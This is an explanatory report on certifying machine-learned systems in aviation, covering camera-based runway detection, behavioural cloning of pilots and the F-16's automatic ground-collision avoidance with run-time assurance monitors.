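The sun was too low for that landing to fall within the operating conditions, so the system did not break its specification, but it failed by the standard of "visible to the pilot". It had also worked on several earlier approaches with the sun below the same limit, so the limit marked where Daedalean was prepared to promise results, not where the system stopped working.

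There were no results for fog, heavy rain or snow. Even in good weather, eighteen faultless approaches would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%. The team had nothing more precise than satellite positions to judge accuracy against, and these could be wrong by about 10 metres. On the first approach, the camera and satellite estimates mostly agreed to within 0.3 degrees, or about 8 metres of height at the closest point in the system's range.

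*PASS* (2026) describes a simulation that generates pictures of an approach together with the exact location of the runway's corners and lines. This removes the uncertainty about the true position, so engineers can measure the error in every frame. These measurements still depend on how realistic the pictures are.

### Noticing when the network is wrong

A guidance system can tolerate some bad pictures if it recognises them as bad. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a check from satellite navigation. The network locates several known points on the runway, such as its corners, and estimates a margin of error for each. Software finds the aircraft position that fits them best, calculates where the points should appear from there, and compares this with where the network put them:

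T = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

Here rᵢ is the mismatch in each measurement and σᵢ is the network's margin for that measurement. If T exceeds its limit, the system raises an alert. In one example the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could fit both that point and the others, so T exceeded the limit and the system rejected the picture.

The check depends on the network's error margins being accurate. If the network locates four corners, it produces eight coordinates. Six are needed to determine position and orientation, which leaves two for the check. If the errors follow a bell curve, setting the limit on T at 13.8 produces a false alarm in one good picture in a thousand. If the network's margins are half as large as they should be, T becomes four times as large, and about one good picture in six triggers a false alarm. A network as overconfident as Daedalean's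 was on new runways might be unusable with this check, even where its position estimates were good enough.

The check also tests only whether the points are consistent with each other. If the network traced a parallel runway of the same size, the corners would fit together perfectly and T would be small. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) belongs to a separate line of research that tries to calculate protection levels, which are limits that the true position error should exceed only with a stated small probability.

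Daedalean designed further checks for pictures unlike those in training. One rejects a picture whose brightness, contrast or sharpness is outside the required range. Another uses four copies of the network, trained from different random starting values, and treats disagreement between them as a warning. But the four learn from the same pictures, so they may agree on a wrong answer. The designers also have to choose how much disagreement to accept, since a strict limit would reject many good pictures and a loose one would let bad ones through. These checks were unfinished in March 2021, and the team flew with them switched off.

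### How many pictures the network may miss

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an illustrative safety budget in which a system may fail to detect the runway on at most one approach in 10,000. Engineers then need to know how often the network may miss the runway in a single picture.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) addresses this step for a simpler task, warning pilots about no-entry signs as they taxi. The system takes 12 pictures of a sign as the aircraft approaches and confirms the sign if the network finds it in enough of them. The target is to miss at most about 2 signs in 10,000.

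Suppose the system needs 7 detections out of 12, and the network's misses are independent. By the binomial formula, the network can then miss the sign in about 8% of pictures and still meet the safety target. But if snow covers the sign in one picture, it probably covers the sign in all 12. In the extreme case where the network finds the sign in every picture or in none, the other 11 pictures add nothing, and the allowed miss rate falls to 0.02%. The same safety target can therefore require a miss rate 400 times lower in bad weather than in good. Pai also notes that a network which does not learn in service always gives the same answer to the same picture, so showing it the picture again cannot correct a mistake.

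### Measuring what people can see

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turn the comparison with a person into a test. They gradually degrade pictures, find the point at which people start to make mistakes, and require the network to perform as well up to that point as it does on the original pictures.

Hu and colleagues asked about 2,000 people online to say whether pictures contained a car. They tested eight kinds of degradation, including blur, changes in brightness, random noise and artificial frost, all selected from a checklist of hazards for computer vision. For each kind, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise to stop people from studying the after-image. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.

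To compare frost with blur, Hu and colleagues needed a common scale. They used an established measure of image quality to score each change from 0, for no visible loss, to 1, for the loss of almost all visual information. They then looked for the score at which people's accuracy fell by more than chance would explain. For frost it was 0.84, which gives this requirement:

accuracy on pictures with frost up to 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original pictures

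A second requirement is that the network should give the same answer for an altered picture as for the original. For frost, this applies up to 0.91. Engineers can check the requirement without knowing the correct answers, and it can reveal unstable networks that look accurate overall. One network ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed pictures but last for consistency.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. That sounds worse than it was. With frost, the accuracy of a widely used network called ResNet50 fell only from 99.57% to 99.07%. The statistical test was also very demanding. A network passes if

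Δ + 1.645σ ≤ 0

where Δ is its loss of accuracy and σ is the uncertainty in that figure. For ResNet50 with random noise, Δ was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061, giving 0.0145. With the same σ, a network that lost no accuracy at all would score 0.010 and still fail. It would have to do a full percentage point better on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which is impossible for a network that is already right 99.5% of the time. The differences between networks are therefore more informative than the fact that all of them failed.

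The method's advantage is that it defines "visible" by experiment rather than by argument. Engineers could repeat the experiment with pilots and runways, and would have to, because the thresholds apply only to the task and type of picture tested. In a set of smaller, blurrier pictures, the threshold for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Pilots also have several seconds to look, see the scene move and know roughly where the runway should be, so a limit based on a look lasting a fifth of a second would probably set too low a standard for the network.

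The requirement applies only where a human can see, so it doesn't cover fog too thick for a pilot, even if an infrared camera could see through it. It also only compares the network's performance on altered pictures with its performance on the originals. In an example that Hu and colleagues use to explain the method, a network passes although it recognises only one in three original pictures and one in three altered ones. A certifier would therefore need a minimum accuracy as well.

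The choice of distortions also limits the tests. Artificial frost covers part of the picture, as ice on a lens might, whereas snow on the ground hides the markings and changes the colour of the runway. A network could pass all eight tests and still fail on a snow-covered runway, or mistake a river for a runway. The tests start from a picture the camera has already taken, so they would not measure what Daedalean's camera lost at dusk, when a person shown the same dark picture might also have missed the runway.

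### What a mathematical proof covers

Tests with altered pictures can only sample the possibilities. Some researchers instead try to prove that no small change to a picture can alter a network's answer. For a picture x and a network f, the usual property is:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i ⟹ f(x′) = f(x)

The requirement is that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than ε. To check this, a verification program calculates the range of values each layer could produce. It splits the problem into smaller cases when the ranges are too wide to show whether the requirement holds.

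Such a proof covers far more pictures than anyone could test. A colour picture 128 pixels square contains 49,152 values. If each can go up or down by up to two brightness levels out of 255, the number of possible pictures has more than 34,000 digits, and the proof covers them all. This is useful protection against sensor noise and deliberate tampering.

However, all of those pictures look almost exactly like the original, whereas fresh snow might change the pixels of a dark runway by 150 levels. Engineers cannot raise ε enough to include snow, because once ε reaches 128, the pictures allowed around any original include a plain grey rectangle. The network would then have to classify the grey rectangle as both a runway and not a runway, because it is within ε of pictures of runways and pictures of fields.

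To prove how the network behaves in snow, engineers would need a mathematical description of how snow changes a picture of a runway, including drifts, tyre tracks and half-hidden markings. Durand and colleagues report that most proof methods deal with pixel noise and do not cover even changes in brightness or scale. Methods that do cover such changes either change how the network is trained or need a full model of how the image forms. The proof would be only as reliable as that model, just as simulations of automatic landing are only as reliable as their model of gusts.

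The property also concerns consistency, not correctness. If the network mistakes a river for a runway in one picture, a proof for that picture shows that it will make the same mistake in similar pictures. The proof does not cover pictures of other runways. Durand and colleagues add that the formal tools are slow and work only on small networks of certain types. They prefer to treat the network as a black box and estimate its failure rate by efficiently sampling simulated conditions, which again requires realistic simulated weather.

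### Where the rules stand in 2026

Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, developers are expected to trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it and the tests that check them. Durand and colleagues explain that this does not work for a neural network because its behaviour comes from its parameters, and no particular parameter corresponds to a requirement such as finding runways in low sun. Each of the four copies of the network in Daedalean's system has more than 2 million parameters.

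EASA and Daedalean proposed a process that adds separate stages for managing data, training the network and checking how it performs on new data. In April 2021 EASA published its first guidance for learned components that assist a person, and it later extended the guidance to systems that work in partnership with a person. Companies can use the guidance to prepare for certification, but it is not law. In November 2025 EASA first formally proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI and invited comments. These have no legal force until EASA adopts them. Even then, a company does not have to follow EASA's acceptable means of compliance if it can show another way to meet the law.

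In July 2026, the FAA still had no settled method for approving such components. That month it released a study it had sponsored of a hypothetical system for steering an aircraft to the runway centreline after touchdown. In the study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) write that existing standards may not be adequate for learned components. The FAA and NASA are considering an alternative in which a company would argue that its system has three properties, called intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent and correctness correspond roughly to validation and verification, and innocuity means that any behaviour beyond the requirements is harmless. Like the Daedalean report five years earlier, the study carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. An industry standard that both regulators could refer to was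 also unfinished when Pai wrote in 2025.

How strict a rule needs to be depends heavily on whether a pilot is watching. Balduzzi and colleagues classed undetected false guidance as "major" when the system advises a pilot, who can look out of the window and correct the error, but as "catastrophic" when the aircraft lands itself. A company can therefore seek approval for a camera system much sooner as an aid to the crew. On an ordinary instrument approach, section 91.175 would still require the pilot to see the runway or its lights, regardless of the network's output.

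## Learning to fly from recordings of pilots

Daedalean's network learned to find runways from labelled pictures, but a pilot did the flying. Engineers can train a program to fly in a similar way, by recording the state of the aircraft and the pilot's control movements, then having the program reproduce those movements. This is called behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. If it works, nobody has to explain how a pilot times straightening the aircraft, because the recordings already contain the timing. The main alternative, asking experts for their rules, had proved slow and left a lot out.

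### What experts leave out

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers at Stanford built expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from specialists. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules, and MYCIN diagnosed infections. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, describes putting specialist knowledge into the program as a bottleneck. One MYCIN rule takes five facts about a bacterium, such as its shape and where it entered the body, and concludes that it is probably a species of *Bacteroides*. The expert also had to rate how certain the conclusion was, in this case 9 out of 10. Some experts found these ratings hard to give unless they could compare the new rule with similar ones.

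The developers therefore worked in a loop. An expert proposed a rule, an engineer entered it and reran old cases, and the expert tried new cases until the program gave bad advice. They stopped when a substantial number of new cases had produced no bad advice. This method relies on experts recognising a wrong answer even when they could not have stated the right rule beforehand. Pilots could judge simulated landings in the same way, though a pilot who sees that a landing is bad may not know which rule to change.

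Later researchers measured how much experts leave out when they teach. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. The researchers compared what the experts said with a full list of 46 steps, compiled with the help of three more surgeons.

| Kind of step | Steps on the full list | Average number omitted | Share omitted |
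|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The experts explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. The researchers then used cognitive task analysis, a structured interview that takes an expert through a task and asks about cues, choices and reasons. The experts described 44% of all the steps before prompting and 66% with it. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe another operation, and found that cognitive task analysis produced descriptions that were about 70% more complete.

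The 73% is a rough figure because it comes from three experts and only five decisions. The full list also came from interviews, so it leaves out anything that none of the surgeons could put into words, and the true share of omitted knowledge may be higher. Better interviews help, but they still left out a third of the operation, even though it divides neatly into steps, unlike the last few seconds of a crosswind landing.

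### Ninety simulated flights

Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, start from the view that people with real-time control skills ordinarily cannot communicate them. Donald Michie had already helped train programs on recordings of people balancing a simulated pole. He had also worked with Sammut, Hurst and colleagues to apply the method to flying, in *Learning to Fly* (1992).

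Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times, steering with a mouse and setting the thrust and flaps from a keyboard. They followed a fixed seven-stage plan in which they took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, flew a circuit with two turns, and landed. Each time they changed a control, the simulator recorded the new setting along with the aircraft's attitude, speed, rate of climb and position. Each flight produced up to 1,000 records, for a total of about 90,000.

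A learning program turned the records into decision trees. A decision tree is a series of tests on the measurements, such as whether the speed is above a certain value, and each path through the tests ends in an action. The team built separate trees for the elevators, ailerons, thrust and flaps in each of the seven stages, making 28 for each pilot. They kept each pilot's records separate because people fly the same plan differently. One pilot may hold a steady height by adjusting the throttle and another by moving the nose up and down, and a program trained on both might mix the two methods.

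*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) gives the elevator rule for one pilot's take-off. If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, the autopilot stops pulling it up. Otherwise, it pulls up firmly as soon as the aircraft is moving. The aircraft climbed at about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot usually did. It went past 4 degrees because the team had paired each action with the aircraft's state a short time earlier, to allow for human reaction time, and had built the same delay into the autopilot. An engineer who read the rule as a requirement to climb at 4 degrees would have specified too shallow a climb.

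The length of that delay was a guess. Pilots take at least a second to respond to a sudden event, but they also anticipate events and prepare responses, and Bain and Sammut acknowledge that there is no way to know what prompted a given movement. In a gusty landing, the prompt might be a lurch felt through the seat or a bend in the trees beside the runway, neither of which appears in a log of instrument readings.

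The finished autopilot flew the complete plan very smoothly, including the landing. The team had pruned branches from the trees when little data supported them, and most of those branches came from the pilots' mistakes and the corrections that followed. This helps in calm air. In severe weather, however, a pilot's correct response to a rare gust may also appear only once or twice in the records, and pruning could remove it along with the mistakes.

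### Rules without goals

The decision trees were explicit rules for a skill that the pilots had not put into words. An engineer could in principle read every rule, but Bain and Sammut report that such rule sets are often very large and hard to understand. They had to heavily simplify the rules for a left turn before printing them.

More seriously, the trees linked situations to actions but did not include the purpose of those actions. People had supplied the goals in handwritten code, which determined when one stage ended and the next began. Within a stage, an autopilot could fail entirely in a situation unlike any in its training, because it had no way to work out which action would return the aircraft to where it should be.

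Later researchers reintroduced some of the goals. In a method Stirling devised in 1995, an expert rates from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each quantity that matters, such as height or speed. A program then uses these ratings to generate a controller, including plans for when a control has failed. Experts may find such ratings easier to give than rules for every situation. Another system used recordings to learn the goals and the control skills separately. It flew manoeuvres in simulated turbulence and reused them in a flight plan that also included new manoeuvres.

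### Helicopter aerobatics from imperfect demonstrations

A team at Stanford applied a different form of imitation to real aircraft, remote-controlled helicopters capable of competition aerobatics. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) explains why even a flip is hard to specify by hand. An engineer has to write down a path that counts as a flip and that the helicopter can fly. Checking that the helicopter can fly it requires an accurate model of the helicopter's behaviour, and the team's basic model was wrong by up to 3g of vertical acceleration in some manoeuvres. Much of the error came from air the helicopter had stirred up, which is hard to measure or model.

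The team asked an expert pilot to fly each manoeuvre about ten times and kept the five or so best attempts. None was perfect, but they went wrong in different ways, so together they held information about what the pilot had been trying to do. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, treat each recording as a distorted copy of one intended flight:

recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + slow drift + random error

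Simply averaging the recordings would not recover the intended flight. Suppose a pilot performs continuous flips and goes 10% faster in one recording than in another. By the time the helicopter has flipped five times in the slower recording, it has flipped five and a half times in the faster one, so it is upright in one and upside down in the other. Averaging the two would produce a motion that no helicopter could perform.

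The algorithm instead starts with an estimate of the intended flight and stretches or compresses the timing of each recording to match it. It then uses the aligned recordings and the model of the helicopter to improve the estimate, and repeats the two steps. The aligned recordings also show how the helicopter responded at each point in the manoeuvre, so the team can correct the model there.

The researchers wrote some parts of the task into the algorithm directly. The pilot tended to drift from the starting point during flips, so the researchers specified that the intended position was fixed, within a margin. They also specified that loops should stay in a vertical plane. Coates and colleagues compare these rules to the advice an instructor gives a novice. Experts may have stopped thinking about such rules, as the Dreyfus brothers suggested, but an engineer can still use them to describe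 the goal without explaining the skill.

A conventional controller then flew the helicopter along the estimated path, with a penalty for straying from it. If the result was poor, the team used data from the flight to improve the model and tried again. Abbeel and colleagues say they could teach a new manoeuvre in less than an hour, and that the helicopters flew as well as their pilot and often better. They also used demonstrations of ordinary flips to teach a helicopter chaos, often considered the hardest manoeuvre in aerobatics.

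The helicopter work shows that a system that learns from a pilot's recordings can fly better than the pilot, at least where the pilot's errors vary and the intention stays the same. The hard part of aerobatics was writing down the path, which standard methods could follow once the team had it. The path for a crosswind landing is easy to write down, but it is difficult to specify how to respond when a gust pushes the aircraft off it, and two good pilots may intend different responses.

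### How small mistakes add up

A program that copies pilots' actions directly can turn a small error into a large one, and ordinary tests can miss this. Suppose every recorded pilot straightens the aircraft close to the runway centreline, but the program drifts 5 metres downwind, to a position that is rare in the recordings. Its next action is less reliable there and may take the aircraft further away, to a position no pilot reached. A test on recordings held back from training would not reveal this, because in those recordings the pilot has always just corrected the last error.

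Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Divide the task into T steps and score each from 0 for the best result to 1 for the worst. Let ε be the chance that the clone chooses differently from the expert in a situation taken from the expert's own flights. Then:

total cost of the clone ≤ total cost of the expert + T²ε

The limit grows with the square of T because the effects of a mistake can last. By step t, the chance that the clone has made at least one mistake is at most tε. If it never recovers, every later step may be as bad as possible. Adding tε over all T steps gives about T²ε/2, which is within the limit.

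A clone that matches the pilot in 99.9% of decisions may still land badly. Suppose it makes 10 decisions a second for the last 20 seconds of a landing, so T is 200 and the error rate is 0.001. If it recovered from each mistake at once, it would spend an average of 0.2 steps in error. If it never recovered, the average could be about 20 steps, or two seconds, and Ross and Bagnell's limit is 200² × 0.001 = 40. For a task twice as long, the limit rises to 160.

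In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger. The clone flies, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the engineers add these answers to the training data and retrain the clone. Over several rounds, the data begins to include the situations that the clone's mistakes produce. If the expert would lose 5 steps recovering from any single mistake, the extra steps lost in the example fall to about 5 × 200 × 0.001 = 1, provided that the clone now errs only once in 1,000 decisions in those situations too.

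Having a pilot demonstrate corrections while a half-trained program flies works well in a simulator but poorly in an aircraft. Someone would have to let the program fly close to the ground in a gusting crosswind. The pilot's controls would have no effect, so the pilot would lack the feedback that the skill depends on. When a gust strikes at 10 feet, there may also be no correction that saves the landing, and then the pilot has no recovery to demonstrate.

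### Two later results on longer tasks

The square of T describes a worst case, and later work has shown it is often too pessimistic. In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra re-examined simple cloning with a standard training method that rewards the program for giving high probability to the expert's actions. They found that the number of recordings needed does not grow with the length of the task if the total penalty for errors has a fixed maximum, however many steps there are, and the program can represent what the expert does.

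A landing can meet the first condition if it is scored once, as a success or a failure. If a clone acts exactly like the pilot throughout 99% of landings, it can add at most one percentage point to the failure rate, whether a landing has 200 steps or 2,000. The once-in-1,000 error rate in the earlier example applies to each step rather than each landing, so if errors were independent, they would affect about 18% of 200-step landings.

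Controls that move continuously are harder to copy, because a clone will almost never match a pilot's stick position exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie proved that in some systems a clone's error in use, relative to its error on the expert's recordings, grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the system naturally damps out disturbances and the expert's behaviour is smooth. The proof applies to clones that are smooth and always respond the same way to the same state, and more complicated clones can avoid the problem. It does not show that an airliner is such a system, but it does mean that we cannot assume Foster's more hopeful result holds for continuous controls such as a rudder.

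### What a copy can be checked against

The requirement for a clone is, in effect, that the program should act as the pilot did. Engineers sometimes express this as "data is the new specification", a slogan that Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) quote in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. Bensalem and colleagues think learned models are unlikely to achieve very high reliability, partly because the specifications needed to check them do not exist.

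Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error as the sum, over all possible situations, of its wrong answers weighted by how often each situation occurs:

error = Σ (1 if the network is wrong in situation x, otherwise 0) × probability of x

A clone's action has to be counted as wrong whenever it differs from the pilot's, and this causes problems with two parts of the formula in bad weather. The first is the weighting. If one landing in 1,000 is in severe gusts, a clone that matched the pilots in every ordinary landing and in none of the severe ones would score 99.9%. Engineers can report severe weather separately, but even an airline with a million recorded landings would have only about 1,000 in severe gusts. If a clone matched the pilots in all of them, engineers could claim a failure rate of no better than about 3 in 1,000, even on the generous assumption that the pilots were always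 right.

The recorded landings are also a biased sample. Crews who judge the wind to be too strong go around or divert, so the landings in the worst weather come from crews who decided to continue. A program trained only on completed landings would have no examples of the decision to abandon one. If engineers include the go-arounds, the program would learn the habits of crews who land from at least 95% of unstable approaches, and it would pass a test of how well it matched those crews if it did the same.

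There is also no right answer to compare the formula with when the wind is stronger than any in the recordings. Testers can find out what the clone does in such wind, but not whether it is correct. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a similar gap in driving. Under the British Highway Code, drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in, and instructors spend much of their time on special cases of such rules. Learner drivers are tested on whether they interpret the rules as other people do, while a clone has only the cases in its data.

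Landing is easier to check than many skills because an independent standard for the result already exists. EASA limits where and how hard an automatic landing may touch down, regardless of how the controller was developed. A manufacturer could therefore train a controller on recordings of pilots and test it in simulated landings, like any other autoland, without comparing it to the pilots. The recordings would help with design, but the evidence for safety would still depend on the model of the wind. Other decisions have no such standard, such as how untidy an approach may be before the crew abandon it. For these, the only available test may be whether the system matches the pilots, and passing it would not show that the pilots were right.

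### Learned controllers in real wind

In most recent research on flying in wind, engineers specify the path and a trained model estimates how the air is pushing the aircraft away from it, rather than copying pilots. In *Neural-Fly* (2022), Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues at Caltech trained such a system on 12 minutes of flight by a small drone, in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. They then flew the drone in a figure of eight in a wind tunnel at up to 12.1 metres per second, about 24 knots. The drone followed the path more closely than it did with established adaptive controllers, even at twice the wind speed in the training data.

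Sunbochen Tang, Haoyuan Sun and Navid Azizan at MIT reported a related method in 2025 that also learns how best to adapt. In simulation it had about half the path error of the methods they compared it with, and it still did better in wind speeds it had not been trained on. Both groups could judge performance without relying on a pilot, because distance from the path means the same in any wind. But an airliner in the flare has only one attempt and a few seconds, so it cannot stray and recover as a small drone in a wind tunnel can.

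Learned programs have also flown full-size aircraft. In May and June 2025 the manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing let one control a Gripen E fighter on three flights, with a pilot on board. Those flights tested combat beyond visual range, well away from the ground, so they provide no evidence about landing in a crosswind.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the United States National Science Foundation, says that learned controllers are hard to verify formally. It calls for new ways of certifying systems in which seeing and steering are closely connected, such as an autopilot guided by a camera. A second program can monitor the system in flight. Nobody can give that program the correct answers to compare against at the time, but it can check limits that people have written down, such as a minimum height above the ground.

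## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

A fighter pilot flying low through hills relies on judgement that would be very hard to write down. The designers of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) specified a limit, that the aircraft must not hit the ground, rather than trying to specify that judgement. The pilot is free to fly in any way that respects the limit. A computer calculates the last moment at which a pull-up would still succeed, pulls up if the pilot has not, and then returns control.

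Auto GCAS is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, an accident in which a working aircraft hits the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious from the g-forces of a hard turn. By the time the system was ready for production, such accidents had destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people since 1979, according to Air Force Materiel Command.

### Predicting the recovery

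The recovery is simple and nearly always the same. The aircraft rolls until its wings are level, pulls up at 5 g and climbs. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes how the computer decides when to start the recovery. The computer predicts the recovery path from the aircraft's current position, speed, attitude, weight and available thrust, including a short delay before the manoeuvre begins. It then looks up the ground heights around that path in an onboard digital map, groups them into bands by distance and keeps the highest point in each band. If the predicted path, with an allowance for errors, comes too close to this terrain profile, the recovery starts.

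The F-16 needed no new sensors for automatic ground-collision avoidance. Computers already controlled its flight, so Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that engineers could add the function largely as software. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the terrain map and the model of the aircraft are domain assumptions. If the map omits a ridge, a system that meets its specification can still let the aircraft hit it.

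### Why preventing collisions came last

Skoog lists three design criteria in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system may manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

The purpose of the system comes last because of how pilots had treated earlier systems. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, reported that flight into terrain was still the leading cause of aircraft loss in the United States Air Force after a decade of work on the problem. They blamed unnecessary warnings, which pilots quickly learned to ignore or avoided by switching the equipment off. Intervening later is slightly riskier, but it could save more pilots overall because they would be less likely to switch the system off.

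The order of these criteria settles in advance a trade-off that designers of landing systems have often left to the crew. Its drawback is that the second criterion limits how cautious the designers can be about the third, because every allowance for error in the map or the prediction makes the system act earlier.

Putting harm first is stricter than simply counting lives. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, studied for the FAA how to certify a version for light aircraft. They borrow a measure from systems that prevent collisions between aircraft:

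risk ratio = collisions with the system ÷ collisions without it

Suppose there would be 100 collisions without the system, and it prevents 90 of them but causes 20 new ones. The total falls to 30, a ratio of 0.3, which looks like a large improvement, but a regulator would still be unlikely to accept the 20 new collisions. LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, on which an automatic safety function contributed to two fatal crashes, as a reason to separately examine the collisions a system might cause.

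### From a complaint to a number

Pilots complained that earlier systems intervened too soon, but a computer cannot check for "too soon". Height above the ground is a poor measure of it because the time left to recover also depends on how steeply the aircraft is diving. An F-16 flying at 450 knots, 1,000 feet above flat ground, descends at about 130 feet per second in a 10-degree dive. A 5 g pull-up uses about 70 feet, so the pilot could wait another 7 seconds and still recover. In a 30-degree dive from the same height and at the same speed, it descends at 380 feet per second and the pull-up uses about 590 feet, which leaves 1.1 seconds. (These figures ignore the time needed to roll level and build up to 5 g.) An intervention at 1,000 feet would therefore be a nuisance in the shallower dive but urgent in the steeper one.

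Skoog's team therefore measured the time left before a recovery would be too late, which they called available reaction time. This measure already accounts for speed, dive angle and the aircraft's performance. The team then had to find how short this time must be before an alert pilot would no longer object to the computer taking over. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes developing the criterion with a recovery that pilots could trigger themselves. Flynn, a test pilot who worked on the F-16 and F-35 systems, told Aviation Today (2018) that extensive testing had led to a figure of 1.5 seconds. The reasoning is that a pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would have pulled up by then.

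The pilots had to say only whether an intervention was unwelcome, much as MYCIN's experts judged the program's advice. Nobody asked them how they judge a safe path between two hills, which is the kind of question engineers usually put to experts. Pilots' habits did influence the recovery manoeuvre, however. In their study of test pilots' trust in the system, Lyons, Ho and colleagues point to its lack of nuisance interventions and to recoveries that match the manoeuvre pilots prefer.

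The figure of 1.5 seconds applies to fighter pilots. According to LeClair and colleagues, Air Force testers treat a dive that leaves more than 8 seconds as routine, one that leaves less than 4 as medium risk and one that leaves less than 2.5 as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a proven automatic recovery. LeClair and colleagues warn that nobody has validated the accident probabilities behind this scale. For a disoriented civilian pilot, they consider an intervention with 4 to 10 seconds left acceptable.

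### Diving at a mountain

To test a system like this in flight, a crew must fly at the ground and trust the computer to recover the aircraft. Engineers simulated every run first. The early runs left at least 4 seconds between the planned recovery and the point of no return. The team then reduced the margin to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew became uncomfortable. On some runs the pilot aimed at a peak in the California desert while staff in a control room monitored height, dive angle, bank and speed, ready to call an abort.

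The tests built on 22 years of work with a research F-16, in which more than 40 pilots evaluated the system and it made over 2,500 automatic recoveries. In 1995 it prevented the loss of the research aircraft. The later programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the 3/N formula used earlier for automatic landings, that record supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560, at least for dives like those in the tests.

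The team also flew low to check that the system did not activate unnecessarily. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* quotes a Lockheed engineer who saw the aircraft kicking up dirt from the desert floor on the final flight, with no unwanted activation.

The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in 2014 and extended it to the F-35 in 2019. The system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one pilot it saved, a trainee who had lost consciousness from g-forces. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 flights into terrain. The saves are consistent with that claim but cannot confirm it, because they exclude crashes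 the system failed to prevent. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

### Replacing the pilot with a program

The recovery logic does not depend on a human pilot, so the same arrangement could guard an aircraft flown by a neural network. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a simpler, fully checked run-time monitor compares the aircraft's state with a limit. When the aircraft is about to cross that limit, the monitor switches control to an equally well-checked recovery.

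In the ideal case, the safety argument doesn't depend on the complex controller. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the recovery would still work if the controller did the worst it could until the next check. If so, the controller may continue; otherwise the recovery starts immediately, and the previous check has already shown that it will succeed. By applying this reasoning to each check in turn, engineers can show that the aircraft stays safe whatever the controller does, provided it started in a safe state and the predictions are right.

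Automatic ground-collision avoidance needs a limit that the aircraft can measure, an action known to be safe, and enough time to complete that action. The F-16 has all three when it is high above the ground, because its height, speed and attitude are known, climbing away from the terrain is nearly always safe, and a 5 g pull-up is quick.

The monitor works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, the pilot is distracted or a program is faulty, so it does not need to identify why the aircraft is in danger. This partly answers the call in *Science of Safe AI* for control systems that can handle events nobody specified in advance. But a monitor can handle an unforeseen event only if the event affects something it measures and the planned recovery still works.

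The main standard is ASTM International's F3269, whose 2021 edition covers methods to "safely bound" the behaviour of aircraft systems containing complex functions. NASA used this architecture in software called the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, which includes a ground-collision module descended from the F-16 work. Durand and colleagues propose a similar division for certifying landing cameras, in which conventionally certified software bounds and monitors the network's output, and the network never operates the controls directly.

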